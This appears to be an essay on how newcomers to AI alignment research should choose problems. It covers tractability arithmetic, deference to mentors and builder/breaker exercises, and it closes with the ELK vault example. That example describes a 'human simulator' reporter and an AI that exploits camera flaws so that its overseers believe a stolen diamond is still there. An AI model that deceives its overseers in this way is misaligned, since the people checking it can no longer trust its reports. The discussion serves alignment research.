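At the end of the year, Kwa defended much streetlighting as sound prioritisation on the grounds of tractability, which is how much progress extra work on a problem produces. Kwa also agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem.

Some invented numbers show how Kwa could be right. Suppose a year of successful work is worth 100 units of good on the hard part and 5 units on an easier problem. If a junior theorist has a 40% chance of success on the easier problem, a year there is worth 2 units on average. A year on the hard part is worth 1 unit on average if the theorist's chance of success is 1%, and 5 units if it is 5%. The easier problem is the better choice when the chance on the hard part is below 2%, but nobody can tell whether a particular newcomer's chance is 1% or 5%.

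The easier problem is worth less if, as in *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, its solution is useless unless someone also solves the hard part. If there is a 10% chance that someone will, a year on the easier problem is worth 0.2 units, and a year on the hard part is worth more if the theorist's chance of solving it is above 0.2%.

| Theorist's chance of success on the hard part | Value of a year on the hard part | Value of a year on the easier problem, if useful by itself | Value of a year on the easier problem, if useless without the hard part |
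|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |

At 1%, the choice depends entirely on whether the easier work is useful by itself. Two people could agree about a newcomer's talents and prospects and still give opposite advice. One might think a better way of supervising today's models makes the world safer whatever happens later, while the other thinks it does nothing unless somebody works out how to aim a much more capable system.

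*Focus on the Hardest Part First* allows starting with the easier problem when this would help with the hard one, or at least show how tractable it is. It treats easy problems with quick feedback as the most suspect, because they make people feel they are constantly making progress.

One commenter thought the post had the default backwards. The commenter would start with the hardest part only if there was some reason to think the whole problem was solvable, most of the value depended on solving the hardest part, and there was no quick way to check whether the approaches to the easier parts would work. The commenter said this combination "barely ever happens". Soares would presumably say that alignment meets the second condition. But alignment often fails the third, since a theorist can sometimes rule out an easy idea in a week and loses little by trying it first.

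### How much tractability can outweigh

Effective altruists often compare problems with a formula, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* sets out. For an extra year of a researcher's time, it is:

good done per extra researcher-year = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved when the resources devoted to it grow by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more researcher-year increases those resources, so it is high when few people work on the problem.

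In the invented example, the hard part is 20 times as important as the easier problem. Suppose 20 people work on the hard part and 100 on the easier problem. A newcomer would add 5% to the first group or 1% to the second, so the hard part is five times as neglected. The easier problem is then the better choice only if it is more than 100 times as tractable.

The post argues that tractability varies by about two to three orders of magnitude in practice. On the scale used by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, importance varies by eight orders of magnitude. If both figures are about right, tractability can decide close cases like this one but can't make up for a very large gap in importance. That should worry anyone who relies on Kwa's argument, because people who favour the hard part often think the gap is very large.

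But the formula describes what happens when a whole field grows a little, so a junior theorist can't use it to tell whether they have anywhere to start. Wentworth's Alice made no progress at all, and an average over more suitable people wouldn't have helped her.

### Most work in any field is poor

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth that most work on aligning systems built with current methods is basically streetlighting, but disagreed about what follows. Gao argued that most work in almost every field is poor, often predictably so and partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. By Gao's estimate, at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contribute nothing to building human-level AI, yet progress towards it has been alarmingly fast. Kwa cited this point in the review of *The Field of AI Alignment* and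 added that expecting alignment to do better sets a very high standard.

Wentworth accepted that 90% of anything is bad, but he thought the problem with alignment was that the work people admire and copy is bad too. Gao replied that the same had long been true of AI capabilities research, where many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper showing how predictably such models improve with size.

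Gao's argument defends the field better than it guides a newcomer. A field can advance on a tenth of its work, but someone who picks an easy project at random still has a nine in ten chance of picking a useless one. They need a way to recognise the good tenth, and experienced people disagree about that. After he and Wentworth agreed that interpretability might work out, Gao named four more promising directions:

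- building models that deliberately show a feared failure, to find out how little it takes to produce one
- studying why neural networks sometimes generalise well and sometimes don't
- making the models that score an AI's behaviour hold up when another system tries hard to exploit them
- finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, including through debate.

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than people, then made a partial exception for researchers who apply singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Several people asked him to explain. One commenter agreed that much of the work Wentworth dislikes is doomed, and that newcomers pick it because quick feedback is comforting. But the commenter thought critics kept repeating the same high-level objection, often apparently without reading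 the papers, instead of showing researchers where a particular project would fail. In the commenter's experience, researchers were usually willing to discuss this and even to change direction.

A newcomer can investigate a specific objection, such as "Your method will stop working once the model can tell that you are testing it", but can't do much with being told that a whole category of work is useless.

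### Following curiosity

Another year-end reviewer gave *The Field of AI Alignment* a +4 and found its account of flinching insightful, but objected that the post reasons backwards from a goal. The reviewer argued that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, without directly trying to "solve the problem". The reviewer also thought it somewhat counterproductive to see alignment as a field that exists to solve one big problem, when it could aim at a deep scientific understanding.

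Anyone who works backwards from a solution needs some idea of what the solution will look like. When researchers can't agree on a field's basic concepts, that idea may be wrong, and so may every subproblem derived from it. A researcher who follows curiosity doesn't need such an idea. A small example comes from decision theory, where puzzles that people had studied for their own sake later became a list of questions for a new theory to answer.

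The reviewer's condition, however, is that a person's curiosity and taste must be "well-developed enough". An experienced researcher puts the same condition on advice about machine learning experiments. The researcher advises people with good research intuitions to forget about what will go into the paper and run experiments that satisfy their curiosity. The researcher advises others to assume that any surprising result has an 80% chance of being a bug, and that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work. An experimenter who runs into bugs and failed techniques every week will soon have better intuitions.

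A junior theorist has neither the intuitions nor the weekly corrections, so the argument from curiosity mainly supports spending some time on problems that will correct their taste, such as a conjecture they can prove or refute, or a toy model they can run. It gives much less support to following their current interests, which may be in mathematics with no bearing on AI.

This sort of work can also lead theorists to the hard part. One researcher, arguing with a colleague who preferred to think about the hard part until it became less confusing, recommended solving individual problems even if none of them addresses the whole. On this approach, you don't become too pessimistic about a direction until you see fairly concretely where it gets stuck, because studying such cases is the main way to make progress eventually. The theorist still ends up facing a difficulty they can't easily resolve,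 but knows exactly which step failed.

### Five years to a useful project

In 2022 Wentworth guessed, from very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first idea to working on something plausibly useful. Their first ideas are much alike. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start with some version of training an AI to help align AI. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent schemes in which an AI infers what people want from their behavior, and Wentworth started with one of these himself.

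The figure depends on what Wentworth counts as useful. A commenter replied that training AI systems to help with alignment is a reasonable direction, though it is a whole research topic and not yet an idea for solving the problem. A newcomer who chose a workable question within that topic might do something useful in months by the commenter's standard but have done nothing useful by Wentworth's after five years.

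Wentworth's five-year estimate supports starting with the hard part as well as counting against it. He was describing most newcomers, not only those who choose the hard part, and he expected people to improve more slowly if they focused on the technical details of one approach. As a rough measure of progress, he suggested how often people change projects because their understanding has changed. By that measure, someone who has given up on three hard problems in two years may have learned more than someone who spent the two years refining one easy method.

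He also thought the five years could shrink a great deal. His very tentative impression was that a summer of training at MATS, much of it spent finding holes in plans, had saved the median participant about three of those years. But he was judging his own students by his own standards, without a comparison group. Two years later, he concluded that training could not replace years of technical study. Both judgements can be right if the training taught people to see what was wrong with their ideas but not to find better ones.

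### What the attempt costs

A newcomer who lives on short grants for five years has to keep persuading funders that they are making progress. Early-career grants often last about six months, so they would need ten in a row. If each of the nine renewals had a 90% chance (another invented figure, and perhaps a generous one), the chance of winning all nine would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The chance would be lower for a newcomer with no results to show.

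*What's the deal with evals* speculates that funders like evaluations partly because they can point to them afterwards, whereas theoretical research has a high chance of producing nothing tangible. This is armchair psychology, but it fits Wentworth's story about why funders keep paying Bob.

The evidence about what happens to people who try the hard part is anecdotal. MATS's figure for how many alumni stay in the field doesn't separate those who tried it from those who never did. The only other evidence is first-person accounts, and people whose projects failed write fewer of them.

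One software engineer describes joining SERI MATS to "solve the alignment problem", an ambition the people around them seemed to share. The engineer spent a lot of time studying mathematics, got little research done, and neglected the engineering they were good at. They eventually decided that they would never match people with pure maths degrees who had competed in international olympiads, and that if aligning AI required only those skills, they were the wrong person for it anyway.

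The engineer then tried interpretability because it seemed tractable, and that went badly too. During a two-week trial project, they fell behind a more talented partner. They decided the research didn't suit them, but by then they had accepted six months of funding to do it. They became useful only when they took over routine programming for a stronger researcher. As the engineer explained it, if a colleague is five times as productive as you at research but only twice as productive at engineering, you can help by doing the engineering. The engineer later went to work for the British government's AI task force.

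So a newcomer can lose a year on a tractable problem that doesn't suit them, as well as on the hard part. The engineer's experience suggests, as Hamming said, that what matters is whether *you* can make progress.

Another MATS graduate had a different regret. They left the programme believing that language models merely simulate the writers of text and are therefore fairly safe, so a little extra training could turn them into superhuman research assistants without much danger. They said so in a talk for people learning about alignment. The graduate later decided that a system capable of real research would need to pursue goals, and that they had been misled by fashionable ideas and by trying too hard to learn from the best current technology. Other researchers still dispute this view, but if it is right, working close to current models had taught the graduate something false about future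 ones.

People burn out on either course. Besides the commenter who had burned out repeatedly on the hard version of the problem, another described burning out during the previous year. Someone who sympathised blamed the pressure on junior researchers to keep producing papers. Working on the hard part also hurts morale, because its best-known researchers are often the gloomiest. A commenter who admired MIRI complained that its extreme pessimism leads people to think that if MIRI is right, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is wrong.

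Another critic thought that theorists have probably lost as much by persisting with doomed approaches as others have by streetlighting, and that many of the research agendas leading alignment researchers had in 2018 have made little progress since. A newcomer who joined one of those agendas and stuck with it would have shown the courage that Wentworth asks for.

### If AI systems take over the research

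Anyone who expects AI systems to do most research within a few years has to reconsider these calculations. If this happens in four years, a theorist who needs five years to become useful will be too late, and one who needs two will have two years left to contribute. An easier project might produce something this year, so on these numbers short timelines favour tractable work.

Machines also reduce the value of work on tractable problems. These problems mostly have answers that can be checked quickly, which should make them the easiest to automate, so machines may soon solve the one a newcomer has chosen. If a machine would have found the same result a year later, the newcomer's work gives the world only one extra year's use of it. People might then do better to work on conceptual questions, which machines will probably take over later.

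This argument has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to choose problems for the machines and judge their answers, and people may learn to do this by solving similar problems themselves. Second, if machines learn to handle the conceptual questions soon afterwards, a theorist who started a five-year apprenticeship in those questions will finish too late to help with them as well.

It is also unclear whether a large amount of ordinary research would add up to a solution. In one exchange about automated alignment research, an optimist cited an older forecast that by 2030 a leading developer would have enough computing power for about 1.8 million years of work at human speed. The optimist thought that this much research could achieve a great deal even at the level of a typical MATS graduate, with each result building on earlier ones. A sceptic expected little more from it than from telling every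 MATS graduate to spend a year trying to "solve alignment properly". The sceptic thought the developers would then decide that the system wasn't making enough progress and take the dangerous step of making it smarter.

The optimist thinks the hard part breaks into pieces that competent people or machines can solve one by one. If so, a newcomer may as well start on a piece now. But if the sceptic is right, more competent work on pieces won't help, and the field is short of people who can see what the pieces leave out.

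*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* is fairly encouraging about tractable work. It compares alignment with earlier engineering efforts in person-years and, citing progress on aligning language models, offers a rough guess that people have done about 10% to 20% of what is needed. But it also concludes that the field is moving too slowly to finish before superintelligence arrives, and that AI systems can't be trusted to do the rest unsupervised. The percentage is little evidence of progress on the hard part, since people usually do the easiest 20% of a job first.

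Another writer who thought the field was far behind rejected the choice between easy experiments and hard theory. They were sceptical of abstract work on decision theory, because nearly all progress in machine learning has come from experiment. They were also sceptical of techniques that work now but will predictably fail on superhuman systems. They recommended identifying a core difficulty, such as people being unable to check a superhuman system's answers, and then testing on current models only those methods that might still work despite it. Their example was trying to detect whether a model is being honest without using any human judgements of its answers. A junior theorist could contribute by working out which methods might still work and why.

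### Limiting the damage, or declining openly

People can avoid some of the costs by following tsvibt's advice to keep a way out and do some legible work alongside. The software engineer's way out was a plan to leave the field if they failed to find a job in it and were turned down for funding twice. A rule like this works best if people choose it at the start, because someone three years into a failing project will find reasons to continue. Keeping up a skill that employers want, such as programming, makes the rule easier to follow.

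One good paper may be enough legible work. The commenter who had stopped grinding out papers still thought a first one was very useful, because it shows that the writer can do research and makes later applications easier. After the first paper, they recommended concentrating on learning early on for anyone with stable funding, such as a PhD student. A theorist on a secure three-year studentship has time to spend the first year confused, unlike someone whose grant ends in March.

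Failed attempts could be legible too. Several commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* wanted researchers to publish negative results, and one recalled how much effort neuroscientists had wasted repeating studies that others had tried but never reported. If Alice had written down which approaches to eliciting latent knowledge she tried and where each one failed, the next person could have started from there, and she would have had something to show a funder. More experienced people could also have checked whether she had given up too early.

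Even so, the hard part isn't a good choice for everyone, and some people already decline it openly, as tsvibt recommended. Research on AI control tries to keep a misaligned system from doing serious harm. A commenter defended it by pointing out that it explicitly doesn't aim at the hard parts. Wentworth thinks poorly of control research, but he can't accuse the researchers of misrepresenting what they work on.

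The usual alternative is to describe an easier project as part of a larger solution. Another participant in the discussion had often heard researchers do this and thought they were promising more than they realised. A part has to fit the whole, and most of these researchers had no idea what the rest would look like and had done nothing to make sure their part would fit. A junior theorist who wants to make this claim should be able to say what the other parts would have to do. If they can't, they can still defend the project as useful by itself, or as practice.

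## The objection that "the hard part" is the mentor's own framing

Before a theorist can work on the hard part, or explain how an easier project relates to it, someone has to say what it is. For most newcomers, that person is a mentor. Some researchers object that the mentor passes on concepts and assumptions along with the problem, and that the newcomer may accept them without ever noticing.

For example, Soares claims that a system's capabilities will start to generalise widely while its alignment does not. A newcomer can spend months asking whether this will happen and how to prevent it. In asking these questions, they assume that capabilities and alignment are separate enough for one to generalise without the other. That may be right, but if it is a poor way to divide up what a neural network learns, someone who works only on those two questions could take years to find out.

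### Borrowed words and borrowed conclusions

Alex Turner's *Danger of suggestive terminology* argues that much of the field's vocabulary distorts people's thinking in this way. "Reward" sounds like something the system wants, but the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin and still learned to run to the right. Turner also finds it odd that people say they worry about "goal-directed optimizers", admit they aren't sure what those are, and decide to work on clearing up the confusion. They have adopted someone else's worry before understanding the concept it depends on.

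A commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment*, another version of Turner's argument, agreed that the terms are suggestive but thought they did little harm once someone had used them in technical work long enough to drop the everyday associations. A junior theorist who learned the terms from a mentor before training any networks may still have those associations.

*Deference* is adopting a conclusion without being able to reconstruct the reasons for it, and it is often sensible. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that if someone you respect has studied AI risk for years and thinks catastrophe is very likely, you should probably take that into account. tsvibt, who has written several posts about deference, thinks nobody can avoid it on most questions.

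Deference causes more trouble when a researcher has to build on the borrowed conclusion. *Dangers of deference* (tsvibt, 2022) argues that the conclusion comes without the detail that produced it, so the researcher can't revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. Suppose a mentor thinks eliciting latent knowledge is the hard part because of sensor tampering. A student who remembers only that conclusion won't know whether a new tamper-resistant sensor should change it.

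People also copy beliefs that the person they admire doesn't hold. One researcher mentored three newcomers who thought they needed a lot of advanced mathematics before they could do anything useful. The researcher, who had to talk them out of this, blamed the example set by MIRI's older technical work and thought its less formal, more philosophical work had been its bigger contribution. But the same researcher also believed that MIRI had contempt for experimental work, until someone at MIRI said this was false.

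### Learning why ideas fail

Wentworth's *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022) recommends that newcomers look for the problems in their own plans, and several commenters raised the framing objection. Radford Neal, a statistician, imagined a newcomer who suggests idea A and hears from a mentor that it fails because of X, then suggests B and hears that it fails because of Y, and so on until the newcomer reaches an idea nobody has had before. Neal asked what would happen if Y was a bad objection and the field needed someone to notice. A newcomer used to accepting the mentor's dismissals probably won't notice. Neal thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in the same room.

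Wentworth replied that he did not teach this way. He gave his mentees little feedback on particular ideas, because he didn't want them to get into the habit of deferring to him. He preferred to have them criticise plans in groups of peers, with occasional help from more experienced people, until they could find the holes by themselves.

This mostly answers Neal's worry about authority, but peers can pass on a bad objection too. Someone in a discussion of MATS raised another risk of learning mainly from peers, which is that inexperienced people who rely on each other may fill the field with naive views. Mentors who step back so that students won't defer to them make this more likely.

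The commenters also disagreed about what counts as a hole. One feared that researchers reject ideas that aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only those guaranteed to fail. If every idea could fail in some way, the field would abandon all of them half-developed. Wentworth answered that a new domain always brings surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail. When a critic describes one way a plan could go wrong, the newcomer should ask how many similar ways there are, rather than just reply that this one is unlikely.

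That is good advice, but how many similar failures a critic sees depends on the critic's picture of AI. Alignment researcher Quintin Pope thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. Pope gave the example of rewarding an AI system for making you smile. Pope agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but had never seen a clear account of the mechanism that would guarantee failure.

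Wentworth replied that nobody can prove such things beyond doubt in a field without a paradigm. He thought most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, while one or two continue with it so that not everyone makes the same bet. This is a reasonable way to divide the work if several people have judged the idea independently. If they all learned from the same mentor to find it unlikely, the one or two who continue are the only check on the mentor's judgement.

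### Shoulder advisors

Wentworth did give his mentees intensive feedback in an exercise meant to build a "shoulder John". A shoulder advisor is an imagined version of someone you know, whose reactions come to mind as you think. Duncan Sabien's *Shoulder Advisors 101* gives the example of a mother reminding her son to take jam tarts when someone offers them. The mentees spent two days learning to imagine Wentworth's reactions to their plans, and a third doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote many of the field's early arguments.

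Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought the most important part of such an exercise might be keeping the imagined advisors at a distance from your own thinking. Kulveit had the impression that too many people had trained "shoulder Eliezers", and that this had probably harmed alignment research on average. The advisors pushed people to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's ontology, the basic things and distinctions he uses to describe the subject. An imagined advisor is especially likely to have this effect because it reproduces a person's typical reactions. It will supply Yudkowsky's usual objection to a plan, but perhaps not the reasoning he would use to recognize when the objection doesn't apply.

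Wentworth said he had called the result a "John model" to keep it separate from the participants' own models. As evidence, he described several conversations in which he disagreed with a participant, who replied that they had predicted this using their John model. The participant could therefore predict his opinion without sharing it. Wentworth admitted that this was not quite direct evidence that they had kept a separate ontology. Two people can disagree about whether a plan solves inner alignment while neither asks whether "inner alignment" is a useful concept.

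A commenter on *Dangers of deference* suggested something similar to the John model. You hold several inconsistent theories and defer to other people only about what *their* theory is, never about what is true. The commenter found this difficult because they were unwilling to adopt other people's language without seeing that those people used it consistently. That reluctance would slow down a twelve-week fellowship, but it is a good defence against the problem Kulveit described.

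MATS answered this objection in a 2023 post about the risks of growing the field too quickly. It told its scholars to "download but don't defer" when they learned their mentors' models. Scholars generally shared an office with others in their stream, but the programme tried to mix the streams in its housing and discussion groups. After a month, each scholar had to submit a plan naming the threat they were working on and explaining how the project would help. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged, which is the best evidence that some of them thought for themselves. The post doesn't report how many others adopted their mentor's assumptions.

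### When everyone makes the same mistake

Another commenter on Wentworth's post, GeneSmith, worried that if the training became a fast track, researchers would be less likely to discover any mistaken belief the mentors had in common, because they would already have heard a plausible defence of it. This might not matter if enough good people worked on alignment without the training, but GeneSmith had seen how prestigious internships work and expected the most talented students to compete for places.

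GeneSmith accepted Wentworth's reply to Neal as an answer to this worry too. The reply doesn't fully address a worry about a programme that most of the best newcomers would want to join, because it was about how one mentor taught about a dozen people.

Earlier, a hundred independent agendas with a 2% chance each gave an 87% chance that at least one would succeed. Suppose instead that they all depend on one assumption, which has a 25% chance of being true. Each agenda's overall chance stays at 2% if its chance of success is 8% when the assumption is true and zero when it is false. The chance that at least one of *n* agendas succeeds is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.92ⁿ).

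| Number of agendas | Chance of at least one success if they are independent | Chance if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 87% | 25% |

The shared assumption matters little with ten newcomers but a great deal with a hundred, and adding more recruits can never raise the chance above 25%. So a single mentor with a strong view does limited harm, but a field that takes its view from one or two people could waste most of its effort.

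tsvibt thinks something like this has already happened. In *The problem of graceful deference* (tsvibt, 2025), tsvibt recalls working on decision theory around 2016 and explaining to people how it would help them understand which kinds of agents are possible. tsvibt now wishes the answer had been that Yudkowsky worked on it, that it seemed interesting, and that "I know math". The longer explanation was true as well, but it made a borrowed choice look like an independent one. tsvibt suspects that deference to Yudkowsky also led people to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI.

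Wei Dai, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, replied that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious, and that people who planned to spend a career on the subject could have studied the strategic questions first. tsvibt answered that each of those questions could take a career, and that nobody can master them all when just starting out. Both points seem fair, but a junior theorist is in the position tsvibt describes. tsvibt's remedy, that people who defer should say so, is also much easier to carry out. Listeners then know that Yudkowsky thinks something, instead of getting the impression that everyone does, and they don't count his opinion several times.

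Wentworth could answer that newcomers make the same mistakes as one another even without a mentor's influence. His post began as a reply to people who wanted to fund nearly everyone because they expected this to produce many uncorrelated bets, whereas he thought the bets would be highly correlated. Training that moves newcomers away from their shared mistakes could make their work more varied, provided they don't all adopt the mentor's ideas instead.

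One way to make that less likely is to bring in people who learned to think somewhere else. A commenter who had switched fields said that insiders tend to share hypotheses, tools, analogies and aesthetic preferences, and so search only a small part of what is possible. The commenter recommended inviting senior people from other successful disciplines to small workshops, and admitted to being among those who would benefit. Wentworth's later plan to recruit physicists is similar, but physicists who all learn about alignment from Wentworth would lose some of the advantage of having learned to think elsewhere.

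### If no defence can succeed

Critics also say that some claims about the hard part are shielded from criticism. Wentworth's explanation of streetlighting is open to this objection because he treats many of the usual defences of easier work as rationalisations for flinching away from the hard part.

One commenter on that explanation thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the central problem. These researchers were intelligent and cared about the outcome, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help. The commenter thought Wentworth's view implied that he could convince them their agendas were doomed. The commenter was pretty sure he couldn't, and wondered why Wentworth didn't think his view implied this.

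Wentworth's post offered one answer, that someone who flinches will always find another rationalisation. The commenter accepted that this could explain why people won't give up their *own* projects. But it would be surprising if they also flinched from sound arguments about every other category of useless work, including categories they had no stake in.

Someone replied that a flinch can distort a whole group of beliefs. A person attached to confining an AI to an isolated computer may come to deny that any AI could be vastly more capable than people. Because of that denial, they then also miss the flaws in other plans, such as releasing AI systems in stages and recalling them if they behave badly.

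Wentworth's impression was that when he explained to people why their research direction was insufficient, they usually didn't deny the problem he pointed out but kept believing their research was valuable anyway.

This version is easier to argue with. It allows that a researcher can understand the objection, and it leaves open whether the research is valuable for some other reason. The version about distorted beliefs may be true of some people, but it is harder to test, because a critic can use it to explain away almost any disagreement. A mentor who suspects it should first say what would count as a successful defence, such as showing that a method still works when the AI controls the sensors. If the mentee then produces one, the mentor has to accept it, whatever the mentee's motives.

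A separate community could make the problem worse, because people who rarely meet anyone who disagrees with them won't hear the arguments that might change their minds. One of the organisers of ILIAD, the conference Wentworth had praised, shared some of his concerns but disliked seeing the conference drawn into a culture war. The organiser thought blanket dismissals of mainstream research were silly, and worried that part of the community was becoming isolated and pleased with itself.

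### Whether abstract advice avoids the problem

tsvibt advises mentors of highly motivated people to be firm but as abstract as possible. A climbing coach who follows this rule doesn't tell the climber where to put a foot, but suggests trying a wider variety of methods. The mentee gets some help and still has room to find a new way of thinking. tsvibt also warns mentors against telling people to trust a particular expert on a key question, because what they really learn is to trust *somebody* on it.

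tsvibt tells mentees to assume that they are already deferring on many important questions, and to find out where. They should be most careful about background questions, the ones that determine what they go on to investigate. People can leave these unexamined for years and by then have built a research career on the answers.

But tsvibt also warns against questioning assumptions lazily. A newcomer may interrupt with "what even is alignment?", which is a real question without a satisfactory answer. But tsvibt thinks the newcomer has often just picked the easiest assumption to question, and is avoiding the lesson a more experienced person is trying to teach. A mentor could misuse this warning to brush off a good question. It would be fairer to ask the newcomer which part of the current project would change if the answer were different, and to take the question seriously if they can name one.

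Abstract advice avoids only part of the framing objection. "Try more methods" assumes very little, but "work on the hard part" assumes that there is one. Alignment might instead consist of many moderate difficulties, or each serious difficulty might be avoidable by some approach, as inner alignment may be. Whether there is a hard part could also depend on how people build advanced AI.

Abstract advice can also assume a great deal. tsvibt tells readers to grapple with the size and complexity of minds, and warns that ordinary science will be too slow. Someone who follows this advice has accepted more about alignment than a student whose mentor says that the third step of a proof is wrong, which the student can check. To tsvibt's credit, he openly lists some of the guide's assumptions at the start, including that alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done.

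A mentor could avoid assuming the answer by asking mentees to find out *whether* any difficulty faces every approach. tsvibt suggests an exercise that would help, in which people claim that no alignment proposal can work unless it does some particular thing, and then try to argue against that claim. This reverses the usual builder/breaker exercise, in which people try to break a plan. The mentor's own view of the hard part is an obvious claim to start with.

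### How to tell judgement from an inherited framing

*Tools for deferring gracefully* (tsvibt, 2025) lists some signs that you may be deferring. You can't easily think of the arguments for your view, what would change your mind, or what the alternative would look like. You associate the idea with a particular person, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. None of these signs proves that you are deferring, and people may not notice them. tsvibt has watched many newcomers go around workshops asking established researchers what to work on, and never found a way to make them see that they were absorbing a consensus.

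A mentor therefore needs a test that other people can check. The most useful one is probably to ask the mentee for the strongest case against the mentor's claim, in a form that its opponents would accept. Suppose the mentor thinks the CoinRun agent illustrates Soares's hard bit. A good mentee might reply that the agent learned its skill and its goal from the same narrow set of levels, and that adding a few varied levels largely repaired the goal. The failure may therefore be better evidence about the training data than about capabilities and alignment in general. The mentee should then be able to say what evidence would help decide between these explanations, such as whether more capable agents need more or fewer varied levels.

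The mentor can also ask the mentee to explain the difficulty without the usual vocabulary. Someone who can't explain the CoinRun result without the words "goal" and "inner alignment" may have learned only how to use them. Another good test is to have the mentee assess an unfamiliar proposal, because a mentee with an inherited framing will tend to find the mentor's favourite difficulty in every plan, including plans that fail for a simpler reason.

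Most fellows would fail at least one of these tests in their first few weeks, but they can keep working in the meantime. They can say that their mentor thinks this is the hard part and that they haven't yet checked. Anyone who disagrees then knows to raise it with the mentor.

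## Exercises in proposing and breaking plans

A newcomer can check a mentor's claim about the hard part by trying to solve alignment themselves and seeing where the attempts fail. Several mentors teach this as an exercise called builder/breaker, in which one person proposes a plan and another describes a case where it would fail. If very different plans keep failing for the same reason, that reason may be the hard part.

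*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) gave the exercise its name and its best-known example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hoped to solve the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The vault and the two reporters

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve of. But a convincing fake would look as good on video as the real diamond, and so would a picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera.

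The predictor could hardly forecast such a video unless its calculations somewhere included the fact that the diamond would be gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The builder's first proposal is to train the reporter on simple cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in cases they can't follow.

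The breaker replies that this training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | There | There |
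| The camera shows someone stealing it | Gone | Gone |
| Someone steals it behind a faked picture | Gone | There |

The training data contains only cases like the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score. Mistakes by the human labellers can give the honest reporter the lower score. If they mislabelled 10 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator would disagree with 10 labels, while the human simulator could match all 1,000.

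In the second round, the builder proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the diamond "gone", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training should favour the direct translator.

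The breaker answers with a better simulator. It predicts what a person who patiently checks all hundred flaws would say, so it matches the operator's labels too. But the AI system may later exploit an effect in the camera's transistors that no human understands. Even the patient person would miss it, so the simulator would still answer that the diamond is there.

The builder can next propose AI assistants that teach people about transistors. The breaker then supposes that training a network uncovers some facts with far less computing power than any kind of science people can follow, so the assistants run out of computing power before they have explained everything the predictor has learned. After several rounds like this, Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough in the worst case. Training would also need a way to prefer the direct translator when both reporters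 fit the data equally well.

A beginner who works through these rounds can see the pattern without a mentor pointing it out. Each proposal gets better answers from people but fails where people can no longer find out what happened.

### The worst-case standard

For each counterexample, the breaker has to describe how the predictor works. Christiano and colleagues mostly used a Bayes net, a set of variables (such as whether the diamond is in the room) linked by probabilities. They knew that real networks are much messier, but they still counted a proposal as broken if it failed in this case, because a predictor could work this way. The breaker has to show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer to a question that the predictor understands and has the information to answer correctly, but doesn't have to show that this is likely.

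The Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted this standard partly because it feared that a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent another. The standard also speeds up research, since a theorist can test an idea against a simple imaginary case instead of waiting for an experiment. But ARC acknowledges that researchers who follow the standard may completely miss methods that work because of some structure in real networks.

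Worst-case reasoning suits beginners, who can often see that a failure is possible long before they can estimate how likely it is. But after fifty rounds, someone may be very good at finding possible failures without having improved at judging which ones will happen.

### The ELK prize

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public in early 2022. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it, and the best entries could win $50,000. A major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so ARC encouraged "dumb" questions. It also told entrants that the most common attack would probably be to suppose that the model picks its answers to do as well as possible on whatever score it is trained on.

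The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC paid out $274,000 in total. Nobody won a $50,000 prize, and ARC had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

One of the winning ideas, from Sam Marks, was that training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and never appears on the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator answers "gone" both times, while a human simulator switches from "gone" to "there".

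ARC's breaker countered this idea by imagining a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would also change sharply, so the penalty could favour a dishonest reporter.

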